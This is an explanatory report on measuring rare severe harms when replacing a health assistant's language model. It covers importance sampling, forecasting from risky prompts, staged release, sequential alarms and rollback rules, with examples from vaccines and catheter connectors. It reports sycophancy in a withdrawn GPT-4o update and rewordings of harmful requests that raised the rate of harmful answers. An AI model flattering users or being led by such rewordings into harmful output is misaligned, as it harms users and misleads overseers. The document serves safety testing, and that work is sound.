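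The method's inventors tested it on Qwen 3 4B and a copy without the refusal pattern, using 200 harmful requests. Among the requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100, they tried to identify those it would grant at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it beat importance sampling. However, this test measures only how well a method ranks requests, and a method could rank them perfectly while estimating every rate ten times too low.

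A critic objected that the variant may fail in different ways from the original. Suppose the original uses insult A once in a million answers and insult B once in 100,000, but the variant uses only insult A. Blending then makes only insult A more common, so the line gives an estimate of 1 in a million, about 11 times too low. The critic suggested capping how far a blend can raise any token's probability above the original's, but was unsure whether the line would stay straight.

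### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use differences between prompts. A prompt's *elicitation probability* is the chance that a single answer to it shows a particular behaviour. Two prompts may both produce only safe answers in a test, although one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in a billion. The forecast works as follows:

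1. Draw a set of prompts from the same population that the deployed model will face.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each prompt.
3. Convert each *p* to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. For the ten highest scores, fit the line log(*S*) = *aψ* + *b*, where *S* is the share of prompts that score at least *ψ*.
5. Extend the line to *S* = 1/*n* to forecast the highest score among *n* prompts.

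The line implies that −log *p* shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the elicitation probability is about 1 in 10,000 for the riskiest prompt in 100, and about 1 in 1,000 for the riskiest in 1,000. Then −log *p* has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase, the elicitation probability will be about 0.6% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and about 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

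Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time. Across all their experiments, the forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test.

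For most of these forecasts, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling enough full answers took a lot of compute. Importance sampling could give the forecasts better inputs, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using its own estimates in a similar way.

The harm rate is the average elicitation probability over all prompts, so the riskiest prompt's probability doesn't measure it. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer among *n* prompts, which is closer to what the health assistant's developer needs. Their forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of 20. Such a forecast can indicate that some future prompt will probably elicit a harmful answer, but it is too imprecise to show whether a replacement meets a margin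 of 1.25.

Later tests produced mixed results. Angell and colleagues reworded their harmful requests to obtain 7,725 prompts, then used 30% of them to predict the highest risks among the rest. The predictions worked well, but the test was easy because the second group was only about twice as large as the first and a random split puts versions of the same request in both.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) measured the chance that a model's response to a real user prompt marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

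The researchers identify two assumptions that can fail. The straight-line relationship has to hold far beyond the tested prompts, and the test has to include the kinds of prompt that will be riskiest in use. They propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate, which cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. Training a replacement this way would change the model, so the developer would need to repeat its other safety tests.

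### Testing dangerous situations more often than they occur

A less safe variant helps little when the dangerous situation is itself rare. If one conversation in 2,000 is an emergency, even a variant that missed every emergency would produce only five dangerous answers in 10,000 ordinary conversations. The developer can instead test many more emergencies than would occur naturally, then weight the results by how common each situation is. The harm rate is

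*h* = *s*₁*h*₁ + *s*₂*h*₂ + …,

where each *s* is a situation's share of real conversations and each *h* is the harm rate within that situation. The table shows an invented test of the evaluated model.

| Situation | Share of real use | Test conversations | Dangerous answers | Contribution to harm per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, clearly described | 0.04% | 8,000 | 80 (1%) | 0.4 |
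| Emergency, casually described | 0.01% | 8,000 | 480 (6%) | 0.6 |
| Everything else | 99.95% | 10,000 | 0 | 0 (upper limit 30) |

The total is 1 in 100,000, the rate assumed throughout for the health assistant. An ordinary sample of 16,000 conversations would have contained about eight emergencies, so the test gives a far more precise measure of how the model handles them.

This method is weak for the last row. Even after 10,000 harmless conversations outside emergencies, the rate of severe harm there could be as high as 30 in 100,000, which would far exceed the other two rows. Lowering that limit to 0.1 in 100,000 would take about 3 million harmless conversations. The developer therefore has to argue from medical knowledge or past incidents that conversations outside emergencies hardly ever cause severe harm.

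Errors in the shares matter too. If the developer found ten casually described emergencies among 100,000 real conversations, the 95% interval for their contribution would be about 0.3 to 1.1 harms per 100,000 conversations, even if the 6% failure rate were exact. A comparison of two models is less sensitive to this error because the same shares apply to both. If the replacement misses 1% of the clearly described emergencies, as the evaluated model does, but 9% of the casual ones instead of 6%, it is 1.3 times as harmful. If casual emergencies were twice as common, the ratio would rise only to about 1.4.

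Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even during a test. This is a minor concern for the assistant, but an agent that can delete files or send money needs to be tested in a sealed environment.

### Comparing a replacement with the evaluated model

A method that underestimates one model's harm more than the other's can reverse the comparison. Suppose the true rate of harm is 1 in 100,000 for the evaluated model and 1.5 in 100,000 for the replacement. If the evaluated model's variant covers all of its failures but the replacement's variant covers only half, the estimates will be 1 and 0.75 in 100,000, and the replacement will look safer even though it is more dangerous. This could easily happen with a distilled replacement, because a change that makes the evaluated model fail may not have the same effect on the replacement's different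 weights.

The developer can check each variant on prompts where the model fails often enough to count directly. If a model gives a dangerous answer 1 time in 1,000, then 100,000 ordinary answers will contain about 100 dangerous ones, and the importance-sampling estimate should agree with that count. Building several variants of each model in different ways also helps, because if their estimates disagree, at least one is probably missing some failures.

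When both models use the same set of tokens, as a quantized copy and its original do, the developer can use the same samples for both estimates. The developer draws half the answers from each model's variant and calculates every answer's probability under both models. An answer's weight for each model is its probability under that model divided by the average of its probabilities under the two variants. A failure that only one variant tends to produce then counts towards both estimates.

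If the two models are equally safe, testing the relative margin of 1.25 for the chest-pain message would take about 31,000 answers from each variant in the ideal case, where the weights are even. With the uneven weights from the indigestion example, importance sampling would take about 800,000. Ordinary sampling would take 32 million from each model.

The inputs must also be identical, down to the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each harmful request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers from about 1 in a million to 19%. The number of answers per request matters too. Llama-3.1-8B initially gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 answers to each request, it had given harmful answers to more of them.

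*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the rate of a rare harm as depending on both the model and the population of prompts. Its method needs only the model's answers, so it suits a developer who rents access to a model. The method searches for behaviour that passes increasingly severe thresholds, then multiplies the probabilities of passing each threshold after the one before. For example, if a tenth of prompts pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the second and a tenth of those pass the third, the final rate is 1 in 1,000.

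They applied it to twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and measured how often the models gave excessively long answers. For the open models, they also measured repetitive answers. The estimates varied substantially between models and between prompt populations. Because the prompts were artificial strings of tokens, the rates allow a controlled comparison but do not estimate what users would experience.

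### Inputs that nobody sampled

Suppose one conversation in a million mentions a particular combination of drugs, and the replacement always gives dangerous advice about it. With 10 million conversations a month, that causes ten severe harms a month. A test set of 50,000 real conversations has about a 95% chance of containing no such case. If it contains none, importance sampling will miss the harm however unsafe the replacement is, because neither model receives the question. The extrapolated line will describe only the other prompts, and the table of situations will have no row for this one. All three estimates could look precise and agree with each other while missing the harm.

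Testers can search for such inputs by trying unusual drugs, dialects and combinations of symptoms. If they find one, the developer can look through past conversations to estimate how common it is and add it to the table. If they find none, some may still exist.

A plain random sample of real conversations is still valuable because it can cover inputs that nobody thought to test. If 300,000 sampled conversations produce no severe harm, the upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the rate of severe harm includes harms from those inputs, as long as future users resemble past ones and the grader recognizes the harm.

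## Releasing the replacement in stages and monitoring it

The health assistant's own traffic, 10 million conversations a month, can supply a large random sample of real use. The developer can introduce the replacement to this traffic gradually, so that few people depend on it before there is evidence about how it behaves:

1. In a *shadow run*, the replacement answers real messages, but users see only the evaluated model's answers.
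2. The developer gives the replacement to a small, randomly chosen share of users.
3. Reviewers compare the harms in that group with the harms among people who still have the evaluated model in the same weeks.
4. If the results meet a standard set beforehand, the share grows.
5. If harms reach a number set beforehand, everyone goes back to the evaluated model.

This is a *staged release*. Software engineers call its early steps a canary release.

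### The shadow run

At Luna's price, a shadow run on a million conversations would cost about $1,600. Both models answer every message, so the developer can use paired tests and have clinicians read only the pairs that disagree. Real traffic can also reveal faults that prepared tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to software for robots and similar agents. Isolated tests missed every case of erratic retrying, which appeared only under live timing, but the shadow run caught it.

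OpenAI does something similar with recorded conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes replacing the old model's answers in recent conversations with the new model's and counting how often the new answers are bad. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company tested this on four GPT-5-series models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at real use. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast direction was correct 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a forecast based on deliberately difficult prompts.

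That is good evidence for replaying real conversations, but the method can miss rare harms. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the method can't measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If the assistant writes five messages in a typical conversation and one of them causes the harm, a harm in 1 of 100,000 conversations occurs in 1 of 500,000 messages, which is too rare for the method to measure.

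A shadow run also can't show how people would react to the replacement, because they never see its answers. Suppose a man writes that his chest feels tight. The evaluated model asks whether the pain spreads to his arm, and he says it does. The replacement then receives the whole exchange and correctly recommends going to hospital. If the replacement had been answering him from the start, it might have told him to relax, and he might have closed the app. The replacement can look safer in a shadow run than it is, because the evaluated model has already asked the right questions.

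The same problem affects harms that build up over weeks, such as a user's growing reliance on false reassurance. For agents, the developer has to simulate the results of actions like deleting a file, and OpenAI's researchers say that making those simulations realistic is a central difficulty. If the replacement belongs to another company, the shadow run also creates a privacy problem, because it sends that company people's medical questions.

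### A small random share of users

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to training systems by trial and error, recommends moving from a shadow run to live users only after bounding the risk. The developer should then assign each user to one model at random, so that nobody switches models in the middle of a worsening illness. Volunteers would make a poor comparison group because they may be healthier or better at describing symptoms.

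Vaccine monitoring has this problem too. Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 18 studies that monitored vaccines in near real time. They warn that the first people to get a new vaccine tend to be at higher risk of the outcomes under study. Early monitoring of the shingles vaccine Shingrix, for example, suggested a fivefold increase in Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, but the increase did not last.

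The two groups should also use the assistant at the same time. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial of monitoring methods in which an older whooping-cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its successor, the opposite of what the researchers expected from earlier studies. Recorded seizures had risen strongly over time, most likely because data collection had improved. The assistant's developer could make the same mistake by comparing the replacement in January, during a flu epidemic, with the evaluated model in September.

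Ordinary canary releases are far too short to detect a change in the rate of rare harms. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests testing a changed prompt on 5% to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. For the health assistant, that is about 17,000 to 67,000 conversations. At the old rate of 1 in 100,000, the developer would expect 0.2 to 0.7 severe harms, and at double the rate, 0.3 to 1.3. A release this short would quickly reveal frequent faults, such as answers in the wrong language, but it would not reveal a doubling in missed heart attacks.

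### Counting to sixteen

Giving the replacement to 10% of users for a month provides 1 million conversations. The developer should expect 10 severe harms at the evaluated model's rate and 20 at double that rate. The actual count will vary by chance, following a Poisson distribution if the harms are rare and independent. If the developer sets an alarm to go off at 16 harms, a replacement as safe as the evaluated model has about a 5% chance of triggering it, compared with about 84% for one that doubles the rate.

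This assumes that someone notices every harm. If only 30% are noticed, the expected counts are 3 for a safe model and 6 for one that doubles severe harm. An alarm at 6 would go off too often for a safe model, so the developer has to raise it to 7, which lowers its power to about 39%, and a replacement that doubles severe harm would pass about three times out of five. Restoring the original power would take about 3.3 million conversations, during which that replacement would cause about 67 severe harms, compared with 33 for a safe model.

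The 30% is an assumption. The true share could easily be lower, and it could differ between the two groups. If reviewers watch the new model more closely and notice 60% of its harms instead of 30%, the count doubles even though the model is no worse. Reviewers should look equally hard for harms in both groups, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

The alarm at 16 also assumes that the developer knows the old rate exactly. If the developer estimates it from the other 9 million conversations that month, the power is a little under 80%. With a comparison group of only 1 million, the power is about 50%. Keeping most users on the evaluated model therefore limits the risk and improves the comparison, but someone also has to check all those conversations for harms.

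### Checking the count more than once

Few developers would wait a month before looking at the count, but each additional check gives a safe replacement another chance to set off the alarm by accident. If they check ten times, once every 100,000 conversations, and each time use the alarm level that would be right for a single check, a safe replacement has about an 11% chance of setting off the alarm at least once.

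One simple rule is to roll back the replacement if its total of severe harms reaches 16 within the first million conversations. A running total never falls, so checking it constantly does not raise the false-alarm rate above 5%. But this rule is slow in the worst cases. A replacement ten times as harmful as the evaluated model would go through about 160,000 conversations before its sixteenth severe harm.

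A *sequential test* sets a lower bar early on and raises it as conversations accumulate. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health organizations, uses one called the maximized sequential probability ratio test. At each check it calculates

*c* × log(*c*/*u*) − (*c* − *u*),

where *c* is the number of harms so far and *u* is the number expected at the old rate. The result is larger when the harms are harder to explain by chance, and the test ignores counts below *u*. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains, the researchers calculate the alarm level before monitoring begins, so that all the checks together have the chosen false-alarm rate.

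*Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (2015) gives an alarm level of 3.63 for monitoring that ends when the expected count reaches 20. The assistant's expected count reaches 20 after 2 million conversations. The table converts the alarm level into numbers of harms.

| Conversations so far | Harms expected at the old rate | Alarm if this were the only check | Alarm in the sequential test |
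|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 300,000 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 500,000 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| 1 million | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 million | 20 | 29 | 34 |

The sequential test has a 92% chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of harm within the 2 million conversations, and when it does, it takes about 700,000 conversations on average. If the replacement is ten times as harmful, the average is about 28,000. However, the sequential test requires stronger evidence at every check than a single test would.

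In this form, a single severe harm in the first 1,000 or so conversations would also set off the alarm. The 2015 work recommends waiting for at least four events, which allows a slightly lower threshold afterwards. That makes sense for a statistical alarm, but a developer should investigate the first severe harm as soon as it happens.

The method has worked in practice. According to Gandhi and colleagues, it revealed more seizures in 2005 after a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and doctors began giving the chickenpox vaccine separately. More than half of the studies in their review checked the data weekly, while *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* checked monthly.

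Late reports are a problem for all such tests. Most sequential methods assume that data already counted will not change, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out, but a patient harmed in the first week may tell nobody until the sixth. Some American vaccine researchers waited 12 weeks for more complete records. If a developer waited that long and replaced models as often as OpenAI does for free ChatGPT users, it would often get the final count after the model had been replaced. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers avoided the wait by estimating the missing reports from past delays. The assistant's developer could do the same once it had data on delays from a few releases.

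### A test that bets on a change

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a sequential test for any behaviour that a program can score from 0 to 1. It works like a gambler who bets that two models behave differently:

1. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Both models answer the same prompt, and the program scores the two answers.
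3. A small neural network, trained only on earlier prompts, has already placed a bet on how the scores will differ. A good bet multiplies the wealth by more than 1, and a bad bet by less.
4. If the wealth reaches 20, the test reports a change.

When the models behave alike, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The developer can therefore check after every prompt and stop whenever they like.

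Small changes may not matter, so the test has a tolerance setting, *ε*. It divides the wealth by exp(*ε*) after each pair of answers, so the gambler profits only if the models differ by more than *ε*. Richter and colleagues set one tolerance at 0.0038, which is how far Llama-3-8B's toxicity scores moved when they changed only its sampling settings. With that tolerance and 4,000 samples, the test detected all five versions of the model that they had trained on unrelated tasks, every time. With larger tolerances, it detected fewer.

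A stricter version of the test, with no tolerance, was run on models whose safety training had been removed in small steps. For Llama, the test raised an alarm within 2,000 samples in almost 80% of runs on even the least altered copies, and in less than 5% of runs on an unchanged model. The test would be an efficient way to check whether the assistant's tone or refusals had shifted. An alarm doesn't show that the replacement is worse, though, because the test also detects improvements.

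Richter and colleagues say that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes. A change in the assistant's rate of severe harm is an extreme example. If the rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000, the scores change by at most 0.00001. The tolerance of 0.0038 is at least 380 times that, so the test would not detect the doubling. With no tolerance, the ideal bet multiplies the wealth by 4/3 when only the replacement causes harm and by 2/3 when only the evaluated model does. If the two models' harms are independent, the wealth would take about 1.8 million prompts on average to reach 20, and even with this ideal bet the test would need to see dozens of harms.

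### How harms come to light

All these tests depend on finding the harms, and each way of finding them misses some kinds more than others. Automated flagging covers every conversation, but it catches only the kinds of harm its designers thought of, and when harms are rare, most flags are false alarms. Its error rates may also differ between the two models. OpenAI acknowledges that signs of risk can be subtle and spread over many messages, so a program that judges each answer separately may find nothing wrong.

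Clinicians who review a random sample of conversations can find harms that the flags miss, but they would have to read about 100,000 conversations to find one severe harm. They will find many more if they read only flagged conversations, but only of the kinds that the flags already catch. It therefore makes sense to use the flagged sample to count severe harms and the random sample to discover common faults that the flags miss.

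User reports can reveal problems that nobody was looking for. But someone the assistant has wrongly reassured will probably be pleased with the answer, and someone who dies can't report the problem. Most people give no feedback. Greene's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* reports that when the American health organization Kaiser Permanente piloted software that drafts doctors' notes, users rated only 14% of 63,000 patient encounters. Those users were doctors in a pilot that depended on their feedback, so ordinary users of a health assistant may well rate a smaller share of their conversations.

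Following up on users' outcomes comes closest to measuring harm directly. The developer could ask users a week later what happened, or check their medical records with permission. Users who agree to follow-up may differ from those who don't, and the sickest are the least likely to reply. It is also hard to tell whether the advice or the illness caused a bad outcome, so it is important to compare the results with those of the evaluated model's users.

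Incident reports from doctors, regulators and journalists describe severe cases in detail, but nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported, and publicity prompts more reports. In 2005, reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome after a new meningitis vaccine increased, but a comparison of rates in the Vaccine Safety Datalink found no association between the vaccine and the syndrome.

The overlap between two sources can help estimate how many cases both miss. Suppose automated flags find 40 cases of delayed treatment and follow-up finds 15, with 6 cases in both. The two sources together found 49 cases, but the flags caught only 6 of the 15 that follow-up found, or 40%, so the true total is probably about 100. This assumes that the sources find cases independently; if both tend to find the same dramatic cases, the true total is higher. Severe harms are too few for this calculation, but a developer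 could use it on milder ones to check whether an assumption like 30% is reasonable.

### Three problems that testing missed

A live test can miss harmful behaviour that users like, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the update made the model eager to please users, even by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users.

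The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and ended the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Including more users in the live comparison would probably not have helped, because it measured users' approval, which was part of the problem. OpenAI believes that several training changes, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted by Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Similarly, higher user satisfaction with the health assistant would not be evidence that it gives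 safe advice to people with chest pain.

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported on much rarer conversations. It estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These figures don't measure how often the model harms anyone. In a test on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, an automatic grader judged that the earlier GPT-5 model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 27% of them and an updated model did so in 92%.

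The earlier model had reached users with a weakness that the standard tests did not cover. Those tests included suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and for other mental-health emergencies only with this work. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says the company was still working on better benchmarks when it launched GPT-5. It describes measuring the problem with new evaluations, data from real conversations and user research, but doesn't identify an event that exposed it.

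OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change such low estimates, and that its own estimates may change materially. The clinicians who judged the answers agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. A developer who changes the definition of harm or the flagging program during a staged release should therefore apply the new version to both models and restart the count.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. None involved a new model. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a fast approximate method of finding the most likely next tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

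Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary groups did not catch the faults. The company gives several reasons, including that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer can still pass a test. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but the company couldn't tell these reports from the usual complaints until the reports became more frequent later that month.

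The routing fault began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among servers made it worse. Two days later, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. A fault small enough to go unnoticed can therefore grow without any change to the model. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, and it replaced the approximate method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient. The case also weakens the assumption that savings are safe if the model's weights don't change. A check that the outputs match has to cover every kind of server and continue after release.

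### Combining weak signals

A hospital may use one language model for dozens of tasks, each with too few errors to show a pattern. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring the abilities that these tasks share, such as summarizing or translating. In its hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarize hospital stays, write up consultations and prepare discharge instructions. A few users of each service report missing information. The hospital has to combine the reports to see that the errors occur when the input is too long.

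The arithmetic supports this idea when the weakness is shared. Suppose three services all rely on the replacement to recognize emergencies, and the expected number of noticed harms in each is 3 at the old rate and 6 if that rate doubles. Monitoring each service alone has the 39% power calculated above. The combined expected count is 9 at the old rate and 18 at the doubled rate, and an alarm triggered by 15 or more harms has a power of about 79%. But if only one service has become more dangerous, the combined expected count is 12 because the other two remain at the old rate, and the power falls to about 23%. The developer should therefore watch both the separate and combined counts and allow for the additional false alarms.

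The proposal has not yet been tested on real hospital data. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very risky uses will probably still need human oversight and separate monitoring, and that the programs that grade answers need checking too. They also suggest that institutions using the same model share what they find. This could help most with rare harms, because ten hospitals with one unexplained case each might otherwise all treat it as bad luck.

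### The rollback rule

The developer should write the rollback rule before any user receives the replacement, because it will be harder to be strict once the savings have started. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) likewise recommends limited rollouts with stopping criteria set in advance. For the health assistant, the rule could be:

| Finding during the first million conversations | Action |
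|---|---|
| The harm count reaches the sequential alarm level | Return everyone to the evaluated model |
| One severe harm has a cause that will clearly recur, such as wrong advice about a common drug | Return everyone until the developer has fixed and retested it |
| Flags, reviews or follow-up stop working | Stop expanding, and return everyone if the fault lasts more than two days |
| No alarm, but 12 or more severe harms by the end | Keep the share at 10% and continue counting |
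| No alarm and 11 or fewer severe harms by the end | Expand, if the replacement also passed its earlier tests |

The last two rows are needed because the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety. Even after 2 million conversations, the sequential test would miss a 50% increase in harm more than half the time. For the upper end of the 95% interval to stay below the developer's ceiling of 2 in 100,000, a million conversations can include at most 11 harms. A replacement as safe as the evaluated model would meet this standard about 70% of the time. If only 30% of harms are noticed, the limit falls to one noticed harm, and the same replacement would pass only about 20% of the time.

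These numbers are choices, and a developer with records of earlier releases should check how well they would have worked for those releases. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) treats the length of the comparison and the rollback margin as settings to test, because engineers often choose them by habit.

The developer must also be able to return to the evaluated model. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) advises rolling back everything the model depends on along with the model. For the assistant, that includes the instructions and safety filters, since a filter adjusted to the replacement may not suit the evaluated model. The developer should rehearse the rollback, keep enough computing capacity for it, and, if the evaluated model is rented, make sure it will not be retired in the meantime. At full traffic, about 333,000 conversations would take place during a 24-hour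 rollback like OpenAI's. If the replacement had doubled the harm rate, about three additional severe harms would occur in those 24 hours alone.

### Testing a risk on users

A critic could say that staged release is an experiment on people who never agreed to it. In medicine, researchers normally need consent before they give patients a treatment that might be worse. If the replacement doubles the rate of severe harm, the first million conversations will include about 10 additional severe harms.

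Developers usually reply that switching everyone at once would be worse. This is true because reports of harm arrive late. Detecting a doubling of the harm rate takes about 700,000 conversations on average, whether they come from 10% of users in three weeks or from everyone in two days, so about 7 additional harms occur either way. If reports take two weeks to arrive, the replacement handles about 470,000 more conversations at a 10% share and causes about 5 more additional harms, compared with 4.7 million conversations and about 47 harms if everyone has been switched.

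But this reply compares staged release only with a more reckless kind of release. The developer could also keep the evaluated model, which would expose nobody to the additional risk. Staged release is therefore easier to justify when earlier tests already suggest that the replacement is acceptable and what remains uncertain can only be learned from real use, such as how people respond to its answers. It is much harder to justify as a cheaper substitute for the emergency tests, which harm nobody.

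Asking for consent would answer much of the objection. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase before a launch for users who want to give feedback. The assistant's developer could ask for volunteers and then assign them to the two models at random to keep the comparison fair. But volunteers may describe their symptoms better than other people do, so the result might not hold for everyone. In Kaiser Permanente's pilot, doctors could also correct each draft before it entered the patient's record, but no one reviews the health assistant's answers before users see them.

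The developer could provide some of that protection by running the evaluated model in the background for everyone in the early group. When the replacement tells someone to rest and the evaluated model would send them to hospital, the user gets the more cautious answer and clinicians review both answers. For a million conversations, this costs about $40,000 at Sol's price, roughly a tenth of the $384,000 the full switch is expected to save each month. It doesn't help when both models make the same mistake, and the developer can't see how users would have reacted to the replacement's worst answers. Even so, given the expected savings, the developer would find it hard to justify leaving the first users without this protection.

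## What switched components in health care show

Hospitals have replaced devices and drugs in everyday care for decades, and some have measured what happened to patients afterwards. Many used a *quality-improvement study*, in which staff change part of routine care and judge the effect mostly from records they already keep. The simplest version compares the months before the change with the months after. This costs little and includes ordinary patients, but the result can be misleading if something else changed at the same time.

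### Catheter connectors that increased infections

Patients who need drugs or fluids for a long time often have a central venous catheter, a tube that runs into a large vein. A small connector joins the catheter to the tubing outside the body. Nurses used to push needles through these connectors and sometimes injured themselves, so manufacturers developed needleless types. A split-septum connector has a rubber seal with a slit that a blunt tube can pass through. A mechanical-valve connector has a moving part that opens when a nurse attaches the tubing. Bacteria that get into either type can reach the patient's blood.

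Jarvis, Murphy and colleagues (2009), in *Health care-associated bloodstream infections*, studied five hospitals in the United States and Australia that had switched from split-septum connectors to mechanical valves. In 16 intensive care units, infections rose from 6.15 to 9.49 per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day), or about one additional infection for every 300 catheter-days. The ratio of the two rates was 1.54, with a 95% interval from 1.37 to 1.74. Fourteen of the units later went back to split-septum connectors, and their rate fell to 5.77.

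Two other hospitals had larger increases. *Increased Rate of Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infection* (2007) compared 24 months before and after the switch at a hospital for long-term patients, where the rate more than tripled. The published 95% interval for the ratio, 2.88 to 3.83, looks too narrow. The rates and the total of 86 infections imply about 20 before the switch and 66 after, and counts that small give an interval from about 2.0 to 5.5. The increase is still far too large to be due to chance.

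The other hospital was the Nebraska Medical Center, which introduced a mechanical valve in February 2005. According to UNMC, the university medical center whose researchers studied the switch, infections nearly tripled in intensive care and more than doubled on ordinary wards. Mark Rupp, who led the research, suspected that microbes collected in a shallow depression on the valve, where disinfectant might not reach them. The valve was also opaque, so staff could not easily see blood collecting inside. After the hospital stopped using it, the infection rate returned to the national benchmark.

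| Setting | Infections per 1,000 catheter-days before the switch | With mechanical valves | After the hospital removed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 intensive care units (Jarvis and colleagues) | 6.15 | 9.49 | 5.77 in 14 units |
| Long-term hospital (2007 study) | 1.79 | 5.95 | Not reported |
| Nebraska, intensive care | 3.87 | 10.64 | National benchmark |
| Nebraska, ordinary wards | 3.47 | 7.3 | National benchmark |

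Hospitals had adopted the valves because needleless connectors protected nurses from needle injuries and the valves were meant to keep catheters from blocking. A hospital that checked only for those two problems could have judged the switch a success. A developer who checks only a replacement model's cost and everyday answers could likewise miss a rare, serious harm.

### Other explanations for the increase

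Sicker patients, less careful cleaning of the connectors, or more blood testing might also explain the rise in recorded infections after the switch. Jarvis and colleagues considered some of these explanations. The hospitals used the same official definitions of infection throughout, and their prevention practices were similar before and after the switch. In The Doctor's Channel's *Mechanical valve needle-free catheter connectors linked to bloodstream infections*, Jarvis said that infection control had been stronger while the valves were in use, which, if so, probably hid part of the harm.

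The choice of hospitals is a more serious concern. *New needleless valves leading to spike in BSIs* (2005) quoted Jarvis as knowing of more than 20 institutions that had recognized the problem. Hospitals that notice a jump in infections are more likely to investigate and publish than hospitals that don't, so the published increases may be larger than the average effect. Some of those jumps will also be partly due to chance, and infection rates tend to fall after an unusually bad period whatever the hospital does. This effect, called *regression to the mean*, could explain some of the fall after hospitals removed the valves.

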